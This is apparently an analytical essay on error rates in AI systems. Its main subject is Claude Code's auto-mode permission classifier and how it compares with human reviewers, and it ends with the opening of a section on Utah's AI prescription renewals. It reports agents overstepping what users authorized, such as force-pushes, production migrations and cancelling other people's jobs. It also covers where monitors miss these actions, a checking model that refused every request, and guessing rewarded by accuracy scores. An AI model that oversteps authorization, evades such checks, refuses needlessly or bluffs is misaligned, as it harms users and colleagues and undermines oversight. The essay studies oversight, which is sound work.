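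A model's accuracy doesn't show how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, compares two models on a set of factual questions. The more accurate model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer the other 52%. If two agents acted on these answers, the less accurate one would make about a third as many mistakes.

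Kalai and colleagues proposed putting a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer, with 0 for "I don't know". If p is the model's chance of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the probability of being correct, p, is above the threshold, t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. With a 1-point penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51, while a model that declined every question would score 0. Both models might have answered differently if the instructions had mentioned a penalty.

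The argument establishes that the incentive exists, but not how much of models' overconfidence it causes. Changing the scoring may take time to change behaviour, since a model trained to guess won't necessarily stop when given a new rule. Moon reports that in a later version of the work by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored below a model that never answered.

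### What benchmarks do now

Some benchmarks now penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives zero for declining. In early November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 68% of questions answered correctly. But it came third on net score, with 46, behind Gemini 4 Carbon with 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 48.

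The published figures imply that Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22% of questions. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% and wrong on under 5%. Fable 5.1 therefore gave about 9 more right answers and about 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon.

The net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the agent is more than 50% confident. For an action that calls for 90% confidence, a wrong answer would subtract 9 points. With that penalty, the same answers would give Gemini 4 Carbon a score of about 18 and Fable 5.1 about −130, a much wider gap than the leaderboard's 8 points. A deployer for whom errors are serious needs the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers so that it can apply its own penalty.

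*Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), which tests models' memory for images and video, states the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt and varies it. One version gives 3 points for a right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one, so the model should answer only when it is more than 25% confident. Another gives 1 point and deducts 4, which raises the threshold to 80%. Comparing the two shows whether a model becomes more cautious when the penalty is larger, and whether the answers it then withholds are the ones it would have got wrong.

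Such scoring is still far from universal. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), several well-known evaluations that measure calibration or abstention, including HELM and TruthfulQA, don't score declining to answer as a separate action on a leaderboard that ranks models. Penalties for wrong answers also increase the effect of marking errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a valid answer can be marked wrong because the answer key omits it. This error lowers the model's score by 1 point under plain accuracy, but by 10 points if wrong answers carry a 9-point penalty.

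A partial fix for tests of whole tasks is to give no credit for work that contains a serious fabrication. Artificial Analysis does this on a benchmark of legal work, even when the document meets every other criterion. This rule removes the reward for bluffing, but an agent presumably still gets no credit for handing the task back to a lawyer.

### Asking when help would make a difference

A fixed score for declining also does not account for who answers the agent's question. An agent that is only 60% sure gains nothing by asking a reviewer who knows no more than it does. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases the decision whether to ask on the probability that help would improve the result, whether that help is a person, a database query or more evidence. It measures failure by the *missed-support error*, the share of cases in which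 the agent acted alone but help would have improved the result.

It is hard to measure how often an agent goes without help that would have mattered (the missed-support error), because nobody learns whether help would have mattered unless the agent gets it. The researchers' method runs alongside the agent and scores each case by how likely help is to matter. The agent always gets help when the score is above a threshold, and also gets it in a small random share of the cases below. The method uses those random cases to estimate the missed-support error, then adjusts the threshold to bring the error to a target the deployer has chosen. It can also learn a better score from the same feedback.

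Kiyani and colleagues tested this on medical diagnosis, questions about data tables, household planning and mathematics, with three models on each. They set the target missed-support error to the rate each model had when it decided for itself when to ask. At that rate, scores learned from the text of each case led to fewer requests for help than the model's own decisions in all 12 combinations of task and model. The models' own confidence was much less reliable than the learned scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence gave almost no information about whether help would matter on the table questions or the mathematics.

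These results show that agents can ask for help less often without missing more of the cases where it would be useful, but they can still miss many. On household planning, Gemini 2.5 Flash acted alone in 34% of the cases where help would have improved the plan, and the method aimed for the same rate. A deployer can set a lower target, but the agent will then ask for help more often.

The method has a mathematical guarantee that holds for any mix of cases, but it is loose. With a 10% chance of random help and the step size from one of the experiments, the 95% guarantee allows the error to exceed its target by up to 74 percentage points after 1,000 cases in which help would have mattered, and by up to 6 points after 100,000. The guarantee is pessimistic, since the error in the experiments settled near the target much sooner, but a bank with 1,000 frauds couldn't rely on the guarantee. The measure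 also counts every missed case equally, however much harm it does.

### Checking the result instead

Sometimes a deployer can check the agent's work directly and doesn't need to know how confident the agent was. Suppose a coding agent writes 100 patches, of which 90 are correct, and the company's tests accept every correct patch and reject 95% of the faulty ones. On average, the tests accept 90 correct patches and half a faulty one, so 99.4% of the accepted patches are correct, even if the agent was equally confident in all 100.

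The agent's own success rate still matters. If only 10 of its 100 patches are correct, the same tests accept those 10 and, on average, 4.5 faulty ones, so only 69% of the accepted patches are correct. Repeated attempts also make the tests less reliable. If an agent cannot solve a problem but may keep submitting patches, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the first 20 will pass. A company that lets its agent retry should therefore limit the attempts or hide some of the tests from the agent.

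Tests cover only what their writers thought to check, so a patch can pass all of them and still delete a customer's data. Artificial Analysis runs one benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, that checks each task with its own tests, and another, FrontierCode, that grades a change by whether the software's maintainer would accept it. The maintainer's approval is a broader standard but harder to automate.

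External checks work best when they take little effort and the agent can run them before its action does any harm. Software patches meet both conditions because a company can test them on a copy of its system. Questions about a data table do too, since the agent can query the table instead of estimating the answer. When a query takes almost no time or compute, the agent should run it every time, and then it doesn't matter that the agent's confidence is uninformative. Looking things up is less dependable when the answer may not be there. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a search finds nothing useful, scoring based only on accuracy still rewards a guess.

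The agent's confidence is more useful where no such check exists. No test can establish that a customer is honest before the bank freezes the account, and the bank often gets proof only when the customer complains. So the bank has to rely on the agent's probabilities, corrected against accounts the bank has investigated, and have its own software apply the threshold. Where a check exists but is slow, such as one that takes an investigator an hour, the agent's confidence can help the bank decide which cases to check.

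The bank would also need some protection against new kinds of fraud, where the agent's confidence is likely to be least reliable. Like Kiyani and colleagues, it could send a reviewer a random sample of the accounts the agent would otherwise handle alone. This works well for freezes, which are few, but it is expensive for accounts the agent decides not to freeze. If a new fraud affected 1 in 1,000 of those accounts, the bank would pay for about 1,000 reviews, or $10,000, for each case it found.

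## What do the error rates of an automatic permission check show?

A company can also have a second model decide whether an agent's next action needs a person's approval. Anthropic built such a permission check into Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer before most of these actions. In *auto mode*, a classifier approves or blocks them instead. Anthropic published the classifier's error rates, so readers can repeat the bank's arithmetic on a widely used product. Here, a false positive is a harmless action that the classifier blocks, and a miss is a dangerous action that it allows.

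### Two stages

Most actions never reach the classifier, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Claude Code automatically allows actions that only read or search files, as well as edits inside the project folder, which developers can review through version control. The classifier handles everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. It uses the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands to decide whether the user authorized an action, which requires more than the action being helpful to the user's goal.

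The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons step by step about the same material and makes the final decision.

| | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The false positive rates come from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The miss rates come from only 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized.

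The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, and it can release them. Adding it can therefore only lower the false positive rate and raise the miss rate. Here it released about 95% of the harmless actions it reviewed and 11% of the dangerous ones. If scores follow normal curves of equal width, d′, which measures how well the check separates dangerous actions from harmless ones, rises from about 2.9 to 3.6. Raising the first stage's threshold would leave d′ unchanged, so the second stage's reasoning is the better option.

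### Filling in the base rate

Anthropic's figures don't include how common dangerous actions are. The 52 overeager actions can't be used to estimate this, because Anthropic collected them for being dangerous. The next table applies the two-stage error rates to a million checked actions at three assumed rates of dangerous actions.

| Base rate | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked | PPV of a block | Accuracy | Accuracy of allowing everything |
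|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% | 99.6% | 99.99% |

If fewer than about 1 in 200 actions are dangerous, removing the check would raise accuracy.

Figures from OpenAI give a rough idea of which row is realistic. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 ran in a sandbox (a restricted environment) without review. The check reviewed the other 720 and denied 7. In a separate test, it caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. If it caught the same share of real ones and all 7 denials were correct, about 8 of the 720 reviewed actions were dangerous.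 That is about 1 in 90 of the reviewed actions and 1 in 1,300 of all actions. The true number would be lower if some denials were mistaken, and higher if real dangers are harder to catch than synthetic ones.

The two base rates differ because the sandbox removes most harmless actions from the count. Anyone using the table therefore needs a base rate and a false positive rate that both cover only the actions the check reviews. Anthropic does not say whether its 10,000 tool calls included the kinds that skip the classifier. If they did, the false positive rate among reviewed actions is higher than 0.4%.

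Trębacz and colleagues also report that 99.93% of all actions went ahead. This figure measures how rarely the check blocks an action, so a check that approved everything would score 100%.

### Why wrongful blocks are tolerable

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about five in six of the permission check's blocks are mistakes. The bank's agent had a similarly poor positive predictive value, 9%, and did more harm than good. The permission check can still be worth having because a mistaken block does much less harm than a wrongly frozen account.

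When the check blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually finds another way to continue, so a wrongful block typically leads to just one retry. Failing to block a harmful action can be far more serious. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an attempt to run migrations, which change how a database is organized, on a production database, which live services depend on. In another internal case, the check stopped deletions that Claude had queued and that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips.

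Compared with allowing everything, the check prevents 830 dangerous actions per million at the middle base rate and wrongly blocks 3,996 harmless ones. It is worthwhile if the average dangerous action does more harm than about five wrongful blocks. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the threshold rises to 48 wrongful blocks, which still do far less harm than losing a database. A PPV of 2% can therefore be good enough for blocking commands, although it would be terrible for freezing accounts.

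The same reasoning casts doubt on the second stage. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, the first stage alone would let through 66 dangerous actions per million actions and block about 84,900 harmless ones. Adding the second stage avoids about 80,900 of those wrongful blocks but lets through 104 more dangerous actions, or one for every 780 wrongful blocks avoided. If a wrongful block costs 10 cents in computing and delay, the second stage saves money only when the average dangerous action costs less than $78.

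However, wrongful blocks do more harm when they are frequent. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In a session of entirely harmless work, the first stage alone would reach twenty blocks after about 235 checked actions, while both stages together would take 5,000. Users who were interrupted that often might turn the check off, which would let every dangerous action through. A company could reasonably want the stricter first stage alone for commands that touch production systems and both stages for everything else.

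### From research preview to default

Anthropic first offered auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview, which users had to switch on. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments and warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supported the change with several tests, including a trial in which auto mode's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan when used in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

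Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and the documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The March post had already called a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who skipped all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action.

If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, about 1 in 5,900 of the actions the check allows is dangerous (a false omission rate of 170 in 995,174). If a careful developer can reliably judge an action for $1 of working time, reviewing an allowed action is worthwhile only when a dangerous one would do more than about $5,900 of damage. Few commands run on a disposable copy of a project could do that much, but a bad migration on a production database easily could. At a company whose agents took 10,000 checked actions a day, the check would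 let through one or two dangerous ones daily.

More users need this advice now that auto mode is the default. In March, users had to choose auto mode. Now developers who have never changed a setting get it too, with a one-time notice that links to the documentation.

The March error rates may also be out of date, since the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then and now uses Sonnet 5 by default. The August announcement included a newer miss rate of 7%, but this was for synthetic attacks, and Anthropic cautioned against treating it as the rate on real traffic. Anthropic also reported that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company using auto mode, included a block, and took this as evidence that the check was "doing real work". But with a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. Somebody would have to examine a sample of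 the blocks at Gusto to know whether they were useful.

### Ambiguous requests

Anthropic found that in the misses, the classifier had usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not authorized a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. The miss rate should therefore be higher when requests are vague.

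*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when similar jobs belonged to other people. For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to change. Another Claude model labelled the agent's actions by this rule, and a human annotator agreed with 44 of the 50 labels they checked.

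The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond the user's authorization. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81%. Of the 253 actions, 93 were file edits that skip the classifier by design. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 32% of the authorized ones.

Auto mode blocked 19% of the unauthorized actions and 20% of the authorized ones across all 253 actions, so a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorized. The PPV of a block was still 55%, far above the 17% calculated earlier for a base rate of 1 in 1,000, but only because more than half of the actions in the test were unauthorized.

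A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem, because when the check blocked more actions, it did not get better at telling unauthorized ones from authorized ones. It caught 25% of unauthorized actions when requests concerned production systems, compared with 12% for low-impact systems, but it also blocked 35% of authorized actions, compared with 9%.

Ji and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because the two tests used very different cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorized and unauthorized targets next to each other. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they include only dangerous actions that people noticed. If the unnoticed ones are also harder for the classifier to catch, it misses more than 17% in real use. Suppose a quarter of dangerous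 actions came from requests like those in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous test. If the check missed 70% of these and 17% of the rest, it would miss about 30% overall. At a base rate of 1 dangerous action in 1,000, about 300 dangerous actions per million would get through instead of 170.

### Rules that nobody stated

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same 128 requests to newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and to Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's check missed 13 of 24 unauthorized actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones. Codex's check missed 78 of 84 unauthorized actions, or 93%, although an earlier version had missed only about 10% of OpenAI's synthetic cases.

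Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of the agent's tools. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its scope, for instance that the agent could delete only files belonging to a particular user and project, and reran the checks on the same actions.

| Permission check | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False positives, original request | False positives, scope stated |
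|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell in all three products, so the checks had become better at telling the actions apart. The percentages are rough, since Claude Code's check missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds with the original requests. The researchers also took the added sentences from the answer key, so those sentences were complete and correct, and busy developers will rarely write anything as good.

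At least some of the misses were real failures by Anthropic's standard, even if nobody had told the classifier the rule it failed to enforce. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. One of Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block is an agent that is told "cancel my job" and guesses which job the user means. If the agent cancels a colleague's job, the harm to the colleague is the same whether or not the classifier had enough information.

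A more capable model did not reliably help, though the miss rate alone would have suggested a great improvement. When Yang and colleagues replaced the model behind Claude Code's check with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 of the 24 actions. But Opus 5.5 had refused to answer any of the second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134 of 224 authorized actions from another benchmark.

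Clear requests also reduce the number of dangerous actions that agents propose. With the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks ended with unauthorized changes. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an unauthorized action. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which used different tasks, found that Claude Code overstepped in none of the runs when the prompt stated what it was authorized to do, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that text. A test with carefully specified requests can therefore understate both the base rate of dangerous actions and the check's miss rate. A company would get more realistic figures by testing with requests its developers have written, including vague ones.

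## Is human approval a safer standard?

The bank's calculations assumed a reviewer who is always right. Real reviewers make mistakes, and this is the best argument for giving agents more autonomy. A person who has to approve an agent's actions may miss more of the dangerous ones than an automatic check would, so requiring human approval could do more harm than dropping it.

### Anthropic's trial

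The most direct evidence comes from a trial that Anthropic reported in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

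The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic's counts give the full comparison.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same commands. If a tester had also checked every command the classifier allowed, the share of commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

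Testers blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

The testers also had no stake in the code. A developer responsible for a company's database has more reason to read each prompt, and motivation helped in a similar task. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), people without medical training missed fewer cancers in mammograms when the researchers first stressed the task's medical importance. Developers may therefore catch more than the 13.6% in their own projects, although the testers were probably more careful than usual because they knew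 about the evaluation.

Another limitation is that Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the classifier blocked. The classifier's 0.4% false positive rate from March was measured on an earlier version and different commands.

### Approval rates and flagged sessions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the approval rate alone isn't enough evidence, because if 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is more telling because it suggests that they push back when they have something substantial to consider. But a user may reject a safe plan because it would build the wrong feature, so the rejection rates for plans and permission prompts aren't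 directly comparable.

Approvals are also poor evidence that users trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes repeated approval partly to habit, fatigue and the need to keep work moving. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval prompts, and for those users auto mode would replace a mode with no review at all.

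Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

Nobody assigned these sessions to a mode at random. Developers working on production systems may have kept manual approval because their work was risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and the share flagged may differ between modes. Suppose the pipeline flagged 1% of 100,000 manual sessions and 3% of 100,000 auto mode sessions. It would have found serious harm in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic's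 announcement doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

### Why people miss rare dangers

The trial's result fits the *low-prevalence effect*, a well-established finding in psychology that people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. Kunar and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%. The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

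When targets are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner and to need stronger evidence before they report one. Their ability to tell targets from everything else (d′) stays about the same. Requiring more evidence for rarer targets is partly sensible, but people don't seem to relax that requirement enough when a miss is especially harmful. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards for finding rare targets reduced the effect of rarity, but rarity influenced people more than reward did when the two conflicted.

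Boredom may explain much of the effect. For *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter. After a quarter of the searches, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses.

Some psychologists have doubted how general the problem is. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people often noticed they had answered too quickly, and missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last response. This is a good reason to let people undo an approval, but a developer who notices a mistake a second after approving a command may already have lost the files.

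*Vigilance decline*, the well-known drop in attention during a long watch, is a less certain explanation for the testers' results. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the classic experiments used brief signals, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on, as a permission prompt does. Kunar and colleagues cite evidence that the decline may not occur when professionals read mammograms.

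A permission prompt is also like an alarm that is nearly always false. In hospitals, only 10% to 20% of clinical alarms need intervention, according to *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, and staff come to assume that the next one doesn't matter. In a survey cited in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *Assessment of nurses interventions in the Management of Clinical Alarms* quotes a rule of thumb that people respond to about 90% of alarms if they think the system is 90% reliable, and to about 10% if they think it is 10% reliable.

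Only 9% of the bank's flags are correct. If its reviewer properly investigated only 9% of the flagged accounts and cleared the rest unread, the bank would catch about 89 of its 1,000 frauds. The other 911 would cost $911,000. If the bank still paid for all 10,980 reviews, the total would be about $1.02 million, slightly more than it would lose by doing nothing.

### Reviewers who expect threats

People catch a much larger share of threats when threats are common and they know to look for them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two thirds of them, roughly five times the share caught in Anthropic's trial. The prevalence of threats probably explains part of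 the gap, but the players had also been warned, and the commands were different.

Even these players were not reliable. They missed 12% of blatantly destructive commands and 35% of commands that went beyond the agent's task, such as reading stored passwords. The command they missed most often, at 65%, ran a script with an innocent name. Players could see from the log just above the prompt that the script sent data to an outside server. They also refused many safe commands. Only about a fifth of them caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

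In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assistant's task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these seven. In a second group, a model handled 8 harmless actions and asked about the other 10, including all seven. People in this group still approved 46% of the seven. A third group wrote its own rules in advance, mostly chose "ask me", and blocked only 40%. All three groups reported a high sense of control.

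The model in the second group escalated all seven actions that went too far, but the protection was lost when people approved them. Refusing all 10 escalated actions would have stopped those seven, but it would also have blocked 3 of the 11 actions the task required. Not every approval was necessarily a mistake, since some people may have wanted the lounge pass.

### Asking a reviewer who makes mistakes

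With a perfect reviewer, the bank's agent should ask whenever acting alone has a higher expected cost than a review. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, add the cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. Let a be the probability that the reviewer is right. In the bank's terms, the expected cost of asking is

c + (1 − a) × [p × M + (1 − p) × U]

The first term is the price of the review. The second is the chance that the reviewer is wrong, multiplied by the average cost of a wrong decision, which is a missed fraud with probability p and a wrongful freeze otherwise. The agent should ask only if the total is below both the expected cost of freezing the account, (1 − p) × U, and the expected cost of leaving it alone, p × M. With the earlier figures of $10 for a review, $200 for a wrongful freeze and $1,000 for a missed fraud, the range of p in which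 asking is worthwhile shrinks quickly as the reviewer's error rate rises.

| Reviewer's accuracy | Ask when the probability of fraud is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% and 95% |
| 95% | 2% and 75% |
| 90% | 3% and 61% |
| 70% | 9.2% and 29.5% |
| Below 53% | Never |

Leaving alone an account with a 9% chance of fraud has an expected cost of $90. Escalating it to a reviewer who is right 70% of the time costs $10 for the review plus an expected 0.3 × ($90 + $182) for mistakes, or $91.60 in total. Escalation therefore costs more than leaving the account alone, although a perfect reviewer would have saved the bank $80.

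Yu and colleagues tried their rule on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. They weighted a missed warm day as heavily as 100 reviews and a false alarm as heavily as 3. The model alone was right on 92.7% of days. When simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time took over the doubtful days, overall accuracy fell to 91.3%. Reviewers raise accuracy only if they are right more often than the model on the days they review, which here meant more than 93% of the time.

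However, lower accuracy did not always mean higher cost. When reviewers were right only 70% of the time and the rule allowed for their mistakes, accuracy fell to 84%. The average daily cost still fell, from the price of about 2.6 reviews to about 1.6, because the reviewers caught some of the expensive misses. Lowering the model's threshold for predicting a warm day, without any reviewer, reduced the cost to 0.6. Before hiring a mediocre reviewer, a deployer should check whether a better threshold would reduce the cost more.

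Yu and colleagues' reviewers make both kinds of error equally often, but a developer who approves every prompt by reflex makes only one kind. For permission prompts, the more useful figure is therefore the share of dangerous commands the reviewer catches. If wrongly refusing a harmless command costs almost nothing, review is worthwhile when

base rate × share caught × damage > cost of a review

Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a prompt takes 20 cents' worth of a developer's time.

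| Reviewer | Share caught | Review pays if a dangerous command does more damage than |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | $200 |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | $1,180 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | $1,470 |
| Tester after 50 prompts | 5% | $4,000 |

If the average dangerous command does $1,000 of damage, a perfect reviewer prevents $1 of harm per prompt, well above the 20 cents the review costs. The average tester prevents only 13.6 cents of harm per prompt, so the company loses money. Reviewing actions the classifier has already allowed is even harder to justify. At $1 per action, review by a reliable developer is worthwhile if the damage exceeds about $5,900, but that threshold rises to about $113,000 if the developer catches only 5% of the classifier's misses, as the testers did.

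Each extra prompt may also make the reviewer worse at judging the others. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. When an automatic guard sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has yet measured how quickly they do when approving agents' actions.

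### Better human review

Anthropic compared its classifier with people clicking through a stream of prompts, which is one of the weaker forms of human review. Part of the problem is that prompts can leave out what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

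Employers can also test their reviewers with planted errors, much as airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tell the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planted targets helped people find more real ones without raising more false alarms, but mainly when the two looked alike. A company would therefore need to plant commands that resemble the dangerous ones it wants reviewers to catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting errors for people who oversee agents, rotating those people between tasks, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work.

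Another approach is to send people only the actions that a classifier has flagged. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about one in six of the actions auto mode blocks is dangerous, so reviewers would have far fewer prompts to read and dangerous actions would no longer be rare among them. But Yan's second group, which worked in much this way, still approved almost half of the seven prompts, out of ten, that went beyond the task. Those prompts gave no reason for the escalation, and a clear one might have helped.

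### Replacing the reviewer and accepting the risk

Suppose a company's agents run a million commands, of which 1,000 are dangerous. At the rates in Anthropic's trial, human reviewers would let through 864 of the dangerous commands and the classifier about 110. A company that relies on reviewers like these should replace them with the classifier. If it kept them out of unease about automation, about 750 more dangerous commands would get through.

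Whether the company can accept the remaining 110 still depends on how much damage each would do. At $100 each they would cost $11,000, which is small for a million commands. At $10,000 each they would cost $1.1 million, and the company might do better to keep agents away from systems where such damage is possible. After reading Anthropic's results, the software developer Simon Willison similarly preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. He agreed that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed.

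The comparison also assumes that the number of commands stays the same. If removing the prompts led the company to run eight times as many, more dangerous commands would get through than before. An increase that large is probably unusual so far, since Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but a company that leaves agents running overnight could reach it.

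The trial is also less relevant where the alternative is a careful review. If a company has two engineers spend an hour checking each change to its production database, the classifier's 89% is no reason to drop that check, because the trial did not test anything like it.

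## What did 99.2% agreement show about renewing prescriptions?

In January 2026, Utah announced that residents could have an AI system renew their prescriptions, the first such programme a US state had approved. The system, from the company Doctronic, covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A spokesperson for the state's Department of Commerce told Axios, in *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), that the AI's prescription recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, but the figure came from a study of a different task.

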